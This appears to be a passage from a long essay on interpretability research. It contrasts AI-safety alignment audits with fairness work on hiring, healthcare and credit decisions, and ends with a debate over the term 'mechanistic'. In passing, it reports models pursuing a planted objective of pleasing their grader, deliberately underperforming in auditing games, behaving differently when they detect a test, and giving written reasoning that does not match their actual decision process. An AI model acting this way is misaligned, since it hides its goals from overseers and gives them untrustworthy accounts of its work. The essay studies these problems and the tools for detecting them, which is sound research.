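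They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind. Some test prompts disguised a harmful request with a trick missing from the training set. Others contained alarming text but asked only for something innocent, such as repeating it in capitals. The linear probe's AUC, the measure used for the pneumonia models, was 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single feature couldn't fit the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite.

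The autoencoder seems to have lost some useful information. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, the probe's score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 after they had adapted the autoencoder to chat data. On familiar prompts, the score fell by less than 0.003.

Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. Early on, a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team cleaned up the data, which presumably improved the linear probe too, so comparing the two methods afterward is a little unfair to the autoencoders. This is close to what happened with asthma in the pneumonia data, where a readable part of the model exposed a misleading pattern.

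Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that they would not have changed course over this result alone. Other groups were finding much the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the autoencoders' apparent advantages, including at spotting bad data, with simple methods that didn't use them. Combining the two gave no consistent improvement over the simple methods alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later tested the features directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

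These results matter less in the search for a hidden objective, because a linear probe needs thousands of examples already labelled as harmful or harmless, and an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding has nothing to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and the DeepMind team still thought it promising for exploring mysterious failures, giving the audit by Marks and colleagues as its example. But an auditor who gets a clue from a feature still has to confirm it, and simpler tools may work better for that.

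### Whether to keep reverse engineering

In December 2025, the same team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, with progress measured on test tasks. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), gives the example of Anthropic's study of awareness of testing in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than more complicated methods.

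Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had already gone further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think the whole programme rests on a mistake about what a neural network is. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect that neurons and circuits are the right level for understanding a large model. They also argue that a leading model is too large to explain briefly. Its parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model wouldn't need terabytes. A shorter account has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

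They also cite disappointing results. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers scrambled layers of the network the maps were supposed to explain. DeepMind researchers spent months finding components involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument from size works against attempts to explain a whole model in a paragraph, but it is weaker against an audit, which has a much narrower aim. One short sentence, "It adds whatever its grader likes", correctly predicted behaviour that nobody had trained. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. They say it can already make models more honest and harder to attack. But it is Hendrycks's own line of research, and steering, a closely related technique, had mixed results in *AuditBench*.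 Steering towards honesty did badly, while another kind, based on reply openings that drew out confessions, was among the best white-box tools.

The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of understanding networks completely. It compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which is slow and often misleading. A proper debugger shows at once how many of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. The essay also argues that future systems will probably be quite unlike today's, so a safety method will last only if people know why it works.

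The essay cites some progress as evidence. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. The author's group can now explain behaviours of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the group did this by training new models designed to be sparse, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on ordinary models. The author also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available tests.

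A sceptic replied in the comments that answering even one question about a model may require understanding all of it, because being sure of the answer requires ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would overturn it.

I think this reply marks where the two sides really differ.

An auditor can find a hidden objective with tools that reveal only part of how a model works, because they can follow up a clue from inside the network by testing the model's behaviour. Certifying that there is no hidden objective requires something much closer to complete understanding, which no current method provides. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety.

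### Who reads an audit

CK, the woman who was refused a phone contract, was entitled to an explanation of one decision in language she could follow. The readers of an alignment audit are instead a few dozen specialists. Most of them work for the company that built the model, and they need access to its parameters to do the audit. They can report a finding as a list of features and correlations if other specialists know how to check it.

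The standard of success differs too. An explanation to CK would have failed if she couldn't understand it, however accurate it was, whereas an audit succeeds if it finds what is wrong with the model, even if no user ever hears about it. If auditors discovered that a chatbot was pursuing its grader's approval, the developer could retrain it to give millions of people better advice. But someone who had already acted on the bad advice would not learn why she received it and would have no way to contest it.

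### What auditors need to see

The two communities agree more about what auditors should be allowed to examine. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, presented at the FAccT conference, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that querying a system and reading its outputs is not enough. White-box access to parameters and activations lets auditors run stronger attacks on the system, interpret its internals and retrain it to see what emerges. They also call for "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. Casper, Lee Sharkey, David Bau and Max Tegmark, who all worked on that paper, later helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), so this is one case of alignment researchers making their argument directly to the FAccT community.

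*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead emphasizes black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit because such access gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It adds that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is reasonable for a credit formula, which gives the same score regardless of who runs it, but doubtful for a language model that can detect when it is being tested, since it may behave differently in ordinary use.

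The evidence from planted behaviours is mixed. In a game run by Marks and colleagues, only the team without the parameters and training data failed. In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Yet black-box tools performed best in *AuditBench*. Those tools let the agent choose the first words of a reply or remove the chat format altogether, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. An outside auditor would have to ask the developer for that access.

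FAccT researchers have their own reasons to want more than query access. Amsterdam could find the bias in Smart Check by comparing results across groups, but needed the training data to try to correct it. Rothstein's experience with the EVAAS code suggests that access to code may not be enough without the right data.

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal a model. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards against this. Rothstein's laptop in a lawyer's office was an early and rather clumsy example. Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had. Otherwise, a reader told that an audit found no hidden objective can't tell whether the auditors searched the network and its training data or just asked the model questions.

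## A safety method applied to bias in hiring

Samuel Marks, who led the audit of the planted objective, has also applied a tool of this kind to a problem that FAccT researchers usually study. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether language models treat job applicants differently because of their race or gender, and whether altering the models' activations would stop it. Safety and fairness researchers seldom work on each other's problems, so the study is unusually good evidence of what one field can offer the other.

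The experiment used 111 real CVs from people in information technology, with the names and pronouns varied so that the same CV could appear under the name Tamika Williams or Todd Baker. A language model then answered yes or no when asked whether the candidate should get an interview. Since nothing else in the CV changed, a consistent difference in interview rates had to come from the name and pronouns. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had used the same method on human employers two decades earlier.

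Each prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The simplest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another warned it at length not to favour or disfavour any group, a third told it to check for hidden assumptions, and the longest set out principles of equal opportunity over several paragraphs. Karvonen and Marks averaged their main results over all four.

### Why the instructions stopped working

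Earlier researchers had found that instructions like these removed nearly all the bias, and Karvonen and Marks found the same when the prompt gave little information besides the CV. In the four open models they tested, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points.

They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The instructions against bias stayed the same, but the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest average gap in the study was about 12 points, and some individual instructions produced gaps of up to 15.

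Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted it. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive wording in a job advertisement gave non-white candidates an advantage, while wording about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. The consistent direction that Karvonen and Marks found may therefore be specific to the models and prompts they chose.

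Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects, so an employer who tested one version would have learned little about the next. When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap in the Meta setting disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The written reasoning did not reveal the bias, because it never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns. In one case the model accepted Tamika Williams, saying that the skills from her government and military career would transfer to a technology company. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, and Baker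 would have had no way to know that his was unfaithful.

Removing names from CVs would not have solved the problem either. In another test, the researchers left out names and added membership of a college alumni network to the CVs. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory.

### Neutralising race and gender in the activations

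Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. They used affine concept editing, which finds a direction in the activations (a fixed combination of them) along which two groups differ. It then gives every input the same neutral value along that direction.

To find the direction for race, they ran a model on short invented passages about Black and white people and averaged its activations for each group. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by how much that activation normally varies. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the direction u. The neutral value b is halfway between the two groups:

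b = ½ × (Black average along u + white average along u)

When the model later reads a CV, the edit changes each set of activations v to

new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v · u, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, measures how far v lies along u. Suppose a layer has only two activations, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the group averages along u are 3 and 1, so b is 2. If a CV produces activations of (4, 2), they measure 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 along u. That is 2 more than b, so the edit subtracts 2 × u and leaves (2.8, 0.4), which measures 2. After the edit, every other CV also measures 2, so this direction gives later layers no information about race. Those layers can still use any information the activations contain in other directions.

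The researchers made this change for both race and gender, at every layer and token. A cruder version, which set the value along u to zero, badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models, usually to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked on the college affiliations, even though the researchers had found the directions using passages without such clues. This is some evidence that the direction represents race more generally, not just a list of names.

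The method is a modest kind of mechanistic interpretability, because Karvonen and Marks located and removed information about race but did not trace how it led to a yes or a no. They also tried to use sparse autoencoders to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, but got inconsistent results.

The edit had some side effects. This table gives the share of candidates each model accepted in the realistic setting, and the change in its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning:

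| Model | Accepted before | Accepted after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.71 |

Karvonen and Marks think the changes in acceptance mainly reflect the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. Suppose the model had started with 12-point gaps for both race and gender, and the edit had raised every group to the level of the most favoured one, Black women. With equal numbers in each group, the average would have risen by about 12 points, but it rose by 13.5. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient overall as well as less biased.

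Nobody knows whether the extra candidates deserved interviews, because the study had no record of which candidates were better. A screener that chose candidates by coin toss would pass a name-swap test despite ignoring their qualifications. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tries to address this with test cases built so that one candidate is better qualified, which lets researchers measure fairness and correctness together.

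The edit requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could not try it on the commercial models. An employer who rents such a model would have to ask its developer to make the edit.

### The four-fifths rule

American employers often compare groups by their impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below four-fifths is a sign that the selection method may be harming that group and needs a closer look.

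Suppose a screening model accepts 50% of Black applicants and 38% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 38 / 50 = 0.76, which is below the threshold. If an edit changes the rates to 45% and 44%, the ratio becomes 0.98.

The same gap in percentage points gives a lower ratio when the employer is more selective. Acceptance rates of 90% and 78%, a 12-point gap, give a ratio of 0.87, which passes, but rates of 10% and 7.6%, a gap of only 2.4 points, give 0.76, which fails. The small gaps left after the edit are therefore reassuring if the model accepts most applicants, but less so if the employer wants only the top tenth.

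The federal government may withdraw the guidance behind such comparisons. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring.

### Traps of abstraction

A FAccT researcher would probably welcome the smaller gaps and then ask what the experiment left out. Selbst and colleagues, a group from law, computer science and the social sciences, gave the standard list of such omissions in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), a paper for the conference now called FAccT. Computer scientists usually work by abstraction, treating a system as inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. Selbst and colleagues argued that this habit leads them into five traps when they work on fairness:

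- Framing: they model only part of the system in which fairness matters.
- Portability: they reuse a tool in a social setting it was not designed for.
- Formalism: they replace a disputed idea such as fairness with a mathematical definition.
- Ripple effects: they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it.
- Solutionism: they don't consider that the best answer may involve no technology.

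The hiring study is a clear example of the framing trap because it covers a single yes-or-no decision. Employers also decide where to advertise, how to word the advertisement and whom to hire after the interviews. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* also had language models play job-seekers, and the results suggest that exclusionary wording could discourage people from applying, a problem that editing the screening model can't fix.

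Karvonen and Marks did better on portability, at least technically, since directions from invented passages worked on real CVs. But they considered only Black and white candidates, and only men and women. A company in a country with different social divisions would have to find and test new directions.

Ripple effects are harder to judge from an experiment. For example, recruiters might check a screening model's decisions less carefully once they are told it is free of bias. The objection about solutionism is much the same as the one Amsterdam's Participation Council had made to Smart Check when it questioned whether the city should screen welfare applicants by algorithm at all.

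### Two definitions that disagree

The formalism trap matters most here, because the name-swap test and the impact ratio measure different things. The name-swap test compares identical CVs, but real applicants' CVs differ, and those differences can correlate with group membership. The bail rule list, for example, produced more false positives for Black defendants than for white ones without using race.

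Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, describe an imaginary hiring model that marks candidates down for gaps of more than six months in their careers. In their example, 40% of the women and 10% of the men have such gaps, often because of childcare. Suppose the model invites half of the candidates without a gap and a tenth of those with one. It then invites

men: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%

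women: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

The model's impact ratio is 0.74, so it fails the four-fifths rule. But it does not use gender, and it passes the name-swap test because changing the names on the CVs would not change its output.

If the model also favoured women by 12 points, about as much as the most biased models in the study, it would invite 46% of women and the impact ratio would be 1. Karvonen and Marks's edit would remove that preference and the ratio would fall back to 0.74, making the model fairer by one definition and less fair by the other.

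Karvonen and Marks chose equal treatment of identical CVs as their standard of fairness, and in their longest instruction they explicitly reject favouring any group. They did not find this standard in the model's activations, where the directions they found were for race and gender. Many people would agree with their choice, and an employer who deliberately favoured women to balance the numbers of men and women could face a discrimination claim from a man.

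Sharkey and colleagues recognise this difficulty in their review of open problems, writing that "it may be hard to identify representations of fairness within models" because understanding fairness requires knowledge of the wider context. They cite Smart and Kasirzadeh for the general point about context.

### Explanations outside the model

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that people sometimes need a "socio-structural" explanation, which accounts for a model's output through the social arrangements around it. Kasirzadeh later helped measure the divide between safety and ethics research.

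They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give only one A, and Mary gets it. She got the A because her final was the best and the teacher allowed only one, a rule no one could discover by studying her paper. "She wrote an original and thoughtful final" does not fully explain her grade, because several students may have written thoughtful papers.

Their main case is an algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues had shown that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost and used that to measure how much care the patient needed. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because Black patients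 had worse access to care. So Black patients had to be much sicker than white patients to get the same score.

An attribution method would correctly show that past costs had a large effect on the score. A reader might find that reasonable and look no further. To see why low costs don't mean good health, the reader has to know that access to healthcare is unequal. Removing information about race would not have solved the problem either, because the algorithm would still have predicted the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues recommended changing what it predicted.

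Smart and Kasirzadeh concede that socio-structural explanations require sociological expertise and are not useful in every case. They also offer no test for telling a correct explanation from one that merely sounds plausible. In the hospital case, the evidence came from a statistical test that compared the actual health of patients with the same score. Some of their proposed remedies for the imaginary hiring model, such as limiting how much continuous experience can add to a score, require an explanation of how the model uses that experience as well as a socio-structural one.

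### The applicant who is turned down

Suppose Todd Baker applies to a company that uses an edited model and is rejected. If the edit works, his name probably made no difference. He still doesn't know why he was rejected, whether the model misread his CV, or whom he could ask to review the decision. If the company gave him the model's written reasons, he couldn't rely on them, because the model might have given equally convincing reasons for accepting him.

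The edit improves average treatment across thousands of applicants, but it gives individual applicants neither an explanation nor a way to appeal. In the European Union, Baker might be able to demand both under the rules that helped CK. In the United States, lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, but that duty does not generally extend to employers.

A safety researcher could reply that none of this is an argument against the edit. These models had passed the usual behavioural tests for fairness, and instructions against bias had then failed under realistic conditions. The internal edit worked in every setting where Karvonen and Marks tried it. A better appeals process would not have protected the applicants, because most would never have suspected that their names mattered. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that prompts are unreliable. Neither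 asking models to explain their reasoning nor adding a statement that encouraged diversity consistently reduced gender bias in hiring.

I find this reply convincing as a case for using the edit where it has been shown to work, but it slightly overstates the role of interpretability. Karvonen and Marks found the bias with a behavioural test, by making the prompts more realistic and comparing groups, and needed the activations only to correct it. They compared the edit only with prompts, not with retraining the model, so the study doesn't show that an internal edit is the best remedy. It also leaves Baker's complaint unanswered, because a company can treat both races equally and still reject him for a bad reason.

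### Tests in healthcare

An independent study in medicine had less encouraging results. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for representations of race in two small Gemma-2 models as the models processed hospital discharge notes. In each model, they found a feature that responded to phrases such as "African American" but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

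To test whether this feature affected the models' answers, the researchers increased its activation and asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. When they increased a similar feature for white patients, the share fell by 1 point in the smaller model and rose by 9 in the larger one. As in the hiring study, the models' written reasoning never mentioned race as a factor.

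Ahsan and Wallace then tried to reduce bias by setting the feature to zero. They began with a simple task in which the models invented a patient with a given condition. These are the shares of invented patients who were Black:

| Condition | No change | Instruction against stereotypes | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
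| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The internal edit worked better than the instruction here, as Karvonen and Marks also found. But the result reversed on more realistic tasks, where the models read a patient's notes and judged the risk of a condition or decided whether to give pain relief. Ahsan and Wallace changed only the patient's stated race and measured how far the model shifted between "yes" and "no". Telling the model not to make assumptions about race reduced this shift in four of five tests. Setting several race features to zero had no effect in three tests and a very small effect in the other two.

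The largest difference was for fibroids, where changing the patient's race from white to Black shifted the model towards "yes" by 0.51 on the log-odds scale. That shift would raise a probability of 50% to about 62%. The edit reduced the shift by 0.05, so the probability would still rise to about 61%.

This disagrees with the hiring study's main conclusion, but the two studies used different methods and models. Karvonen and Marks moved activations to a midpoint along one direction in every layer of larger models. Ahsan and Wallace switched off sparse autoencoder features, mostly in one layer, and switching them off in five layers worked no better. A sparse autoencoder can miss information that a simple direction captures, as DeepMind's team found with harmful requests. Ahsan and Wallace suggest another possible explanation, that race is more entangled with medical concepts in realistic notes.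 If so, removing it completely could also remove information that a doctor needs.

Other work also suggests that race is hard to isolate. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that information about a patient's gender was concentrated in the middle layers and easy to alter, while information about race was more spread out and could only be partly altered.

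In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) asked three models to guess patients' race from indirect clues in clinical notes, such as the language they spoke. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. The researchers looked for neurons associated with each group and reversed their effects on the cases the models had got wrong. Reversing neurons linked to explicit racial terms corrected about 75% to 100% of these errors, depending on the model. Reversing neurons linked to countries and languages worked less well, and reversing effects too strongly made some models stop giving usable answers. The task partly explains the high success rates, because a model that can no longer answer "Asian" has only two options left. The researchers did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

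*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) examines instructions against bias and edits that subtract a direction from a model's last few layers, and warns that reducing one bias can worsen others. Karvonen and Marks measured only racial and gender bias, so an employer who used their edit would still need to check whether the model discriminates by age or disability.

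## Attempts to settle the vocabulary

Researchers have often tried to make "interpretability" more precise, sometimes by adding an adjective. The one that caught on was "mechanistic", which had a fairly clear meaning at first but lost it within a few years.

### A name for the study of circuits

Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while at OpenAI. At the time, machine learning research was mostly about classifying images, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps of influential pixels. Critics had begun to show that many of these maps were unreliable. Olah's group was instead tracing circuits through the weights of an image classifier, and he has since confirmed that he wanted a name to set this work apart. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) covers the term's later history.

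The name "mechanistic interpretability" suited the work of Olah's group, which was looking for causal mechanisms inside a network, or rules by which some variables determine others. In 2021, after some of the researchers had moved to Anthropic, they compared their task to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read.

That year they also switched from image models to language models, whose insides researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been examining in much the same way since about 2016. The NLP researchers' workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018 and soon became one of the most popular in the field. These researchers trained probes, studied attention and looked at single neurons, and had never relied much on saliency maps. They had already had some of the arguments that later arose over sparse autoencoders. For example, some badly designed probes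 had seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

The newcomers generally came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many thought language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models better could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they rarely published in academic venues, and some opposed doing so because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed.

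Activation patching is an example of a method whose early history was overlooked. It copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda credited it to a paper from that year, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020, one of them to study gender bias in language models. A standard tool of mechanistic interpretability therefore came partly from fairness research.

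When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that they were reinventing old methods. But the newcomers also brought students, enthusiasm and money, including millions of dollars in grants from charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. Many NLP researchers started to call their own work mechanistic too.

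Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older field, and much of their evidence of friction comes from social media posts, so the newcomers might give a different account. Readers can easily check the earlier papers, though.

### Four meanings and three methods

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use:

- Narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output through its internal representations.
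- Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals.
- Narrow cultural: any research by the community that grew up around the term.
- Broad cultural: any research on interpretability in AI, especially in language models.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a hiring model uses applicants' race. She could train a linear probe to predict an applicant's race from the model's activations. She could use activation patching, which means running the model on two CVs that differ only in the name, copying some activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the decision changes. Or she could do a behavioural test, comparing the model's decisions on the two CVs without looking inside it.

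| Meaning | Linear probe | Activation patching | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | No | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | Depends on the researcher | Depends on the researcher | Depends on the researcher |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The probe is not mechanistic in the narrow technical sense because it shows only that the activations contain information about race, which the model might never use.

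Some causality researchers want a stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Few mechanistic studies would meet it. For example, one of the field's best-known findings concerns induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Working with other heads, they find an earlier "A" and attend to whatever came after it. To meet the stricter definition, researchers would also have to explain how the model detects the repeating pattern and how it turns the result into a prediction.

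The narrow cultural meaning is the strangest of the four because whether an experiment counts as mechanistic depends on who does it. In his guide, Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper he credited with inventing it, which used the method to edit a model. The community has also adopted gradient-based attribution, which belongs to the family of methods Olah had wanted to exclude.

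### How people use the term now

In 2026, a LessWrong user asked whether people really used the term "mechanistic interpretability" for linear probes, which the user thought would be perverse. Another user replied that they did, and pointed to the posters at that year's mechanistic interpretability workshop.

The same discussion included a warning for newcomers about older claims that mechanistic interpretability would let people detect deceptive alignment. Before about 2024, such claims probably referred to reverse engineering a network's computation, which people now tend to call "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. A newcomer who applies the current meaning could think the claims were about probes.

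Workshop organisers have broadened their descriptions of the field too. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Barez, Chan and colleagues described it as the study of reverse-engineering trained networks. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) welcomed papers on anything that helps people use a network's internal states to understand it, and promised "an expansive view" of what that might include. For the July 2026 meeting in Seoul, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno defined the field as "the study of how neural networks function", which doesn't mention internals. They planned to have participants debate the pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

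One paper at the Seoul workshop shows how much the term's meaning has changed. According to BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, the paper was about predicting reasoning models' behavior to steer them better. Wojciech Samek, a co-author, had helped develop a saliency method that was already in use when Olah chose the term to distinguish his work from saliency maps.

### Conditions for a mechanistic explanation

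Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to restore a technical meaning. They call an explanation of a neural network mechanistic only if it meets four conditions:

- Model-level: it explains the network itself, and not the larger system that chooses words from the network's output or gives it tools.
- Ontic: it refers to real things. A story in which the aether pushes a pen off a desk describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
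- Causal-mechanistic: it gives the steps from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but gives no steps.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

These conditions rule out linear probes and behavioural tests. They also rule out reading a model's written reasoning, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi class as an explanation of the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to avoid mislabelling this work, and don't mean to belittle any of it.

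They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness that people often confuse. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, its explanation matched the model's output but not the steps it had used.

This distinction is useful even to people who reject the rest of the definition. The definition adds little in the bail case, since a rule list is not a neural network and anyone can already see its steps. It doesn't help CK much either, because a complete chain of causes would probably have been too long for her to use.

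This definition applies most directly to the hidden-objective audit, but it excludes much of what worked there. The successful teams searched the training data and tricked the model into writing the user's next message, and neither method is mechanistic by this definition. Finding a relevant feature with a sparse autoencoder would qualify only if the auditor also traced how the feature affected the answer. Even the graph of Haiku's addition doesn't qualify, because it leaves gaps in the chain of causes.

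The ontic condition is also hard to check, because nobody can directly observe whether a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science. If an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, and the activations also respond to interventions as representations should, it would be close to a miracle if the explanation were far from the truth. This argument is reasonable when only one explanation does this well, but less convincing when several incompatible ones do, as researchers have found in toy networks.

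Their definition also can't settle how detailed an explanation should be. They accept that this depends on the reader's purpose, since steering a model roughly requires less precision than guaranteeing that it is safe. They also see a limit in the model-level condition, because people deal with systems, and when a system combines several models, an account of one network may not explain what the whole system does.

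### Sorting explanations by reader

In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) propose dividing the field by who reads the explanation. BLUE explanations are for customers, patients and other users, and are supposed to be simple and serve trust, law and ethics. RED explanations are for experts who explore, debug or audit a model. They can be complicated but must be faithful to the model. The colours come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it.

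Biecek and Samek complain that people judge RED work by BLUE standards. Reviewers often ask for a study with ordinary users even when a method is meant only for engineers. Biecek and Samek would instead ask whether a method measurably benefits its intended readers. They know that other writers list many more kinds of reader, but they chose two so that people could remember them.

The division between RED and BLUE explanations clears up one confusion, since an audit for specialists and a letter to a customer have to meet different standards. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025), a proposal for governing AI, adopts the division, using RED explanations for internal checks and documentation and BLUE ones to help people understand and contest decisions.

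Biecek and Samek list faithfulness as a desirable quality of RED explanations but describe good BLUE ones only as simple and easy to understand. This omission is a problem in the phone contract example, where the company's "equal weighting" explanation to CK was simple but possibly unfaithful. The company also had less reason than an engineer would to make sure that its explanation was accurate.

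The bail score doesn't fit neatly into either group, because a defendant and a statistician can both use the CORELS list, which is simple and is exactly what the model computes. The division is more useful for large networks, where an account that an expert would accept is usually too complicated for anyone else. Judges and outside regulators are also hard to place, because they need to check the company's claims but may have no training in machine learning.

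### Sorting claims by evidence

An older proposal leaves the word alone and asks for better evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it, in terms a human can understand. They thought that researchers mostly relied on knowing it when they saw it, and proposed three levels of evaluation:

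| Level | People | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users or experts | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the model's help |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers predict what the model will output |
| Functionally grounded | None | A formal measure | A program counts the rules in a model |

The lowest level of evaluation in Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy uses measures that require no human subjects. These measures are only as good as the evidence that connects them to human understanding, so Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended them mainly for types of model that researchers had already tested with users.

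CORELS uses a measure of this kind when it adds a penalty for each rule. The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were human-grounded. They found that being able to predict a model's output did not help people catch its mistakes, which shows why the levels need to be kept separate. Showing that the bail list helps judges would require testing it with judges. For the phone contract, the equivalent would be to test whether customers who receive an explanation can find a mistake in their data or decide whether to appeal.

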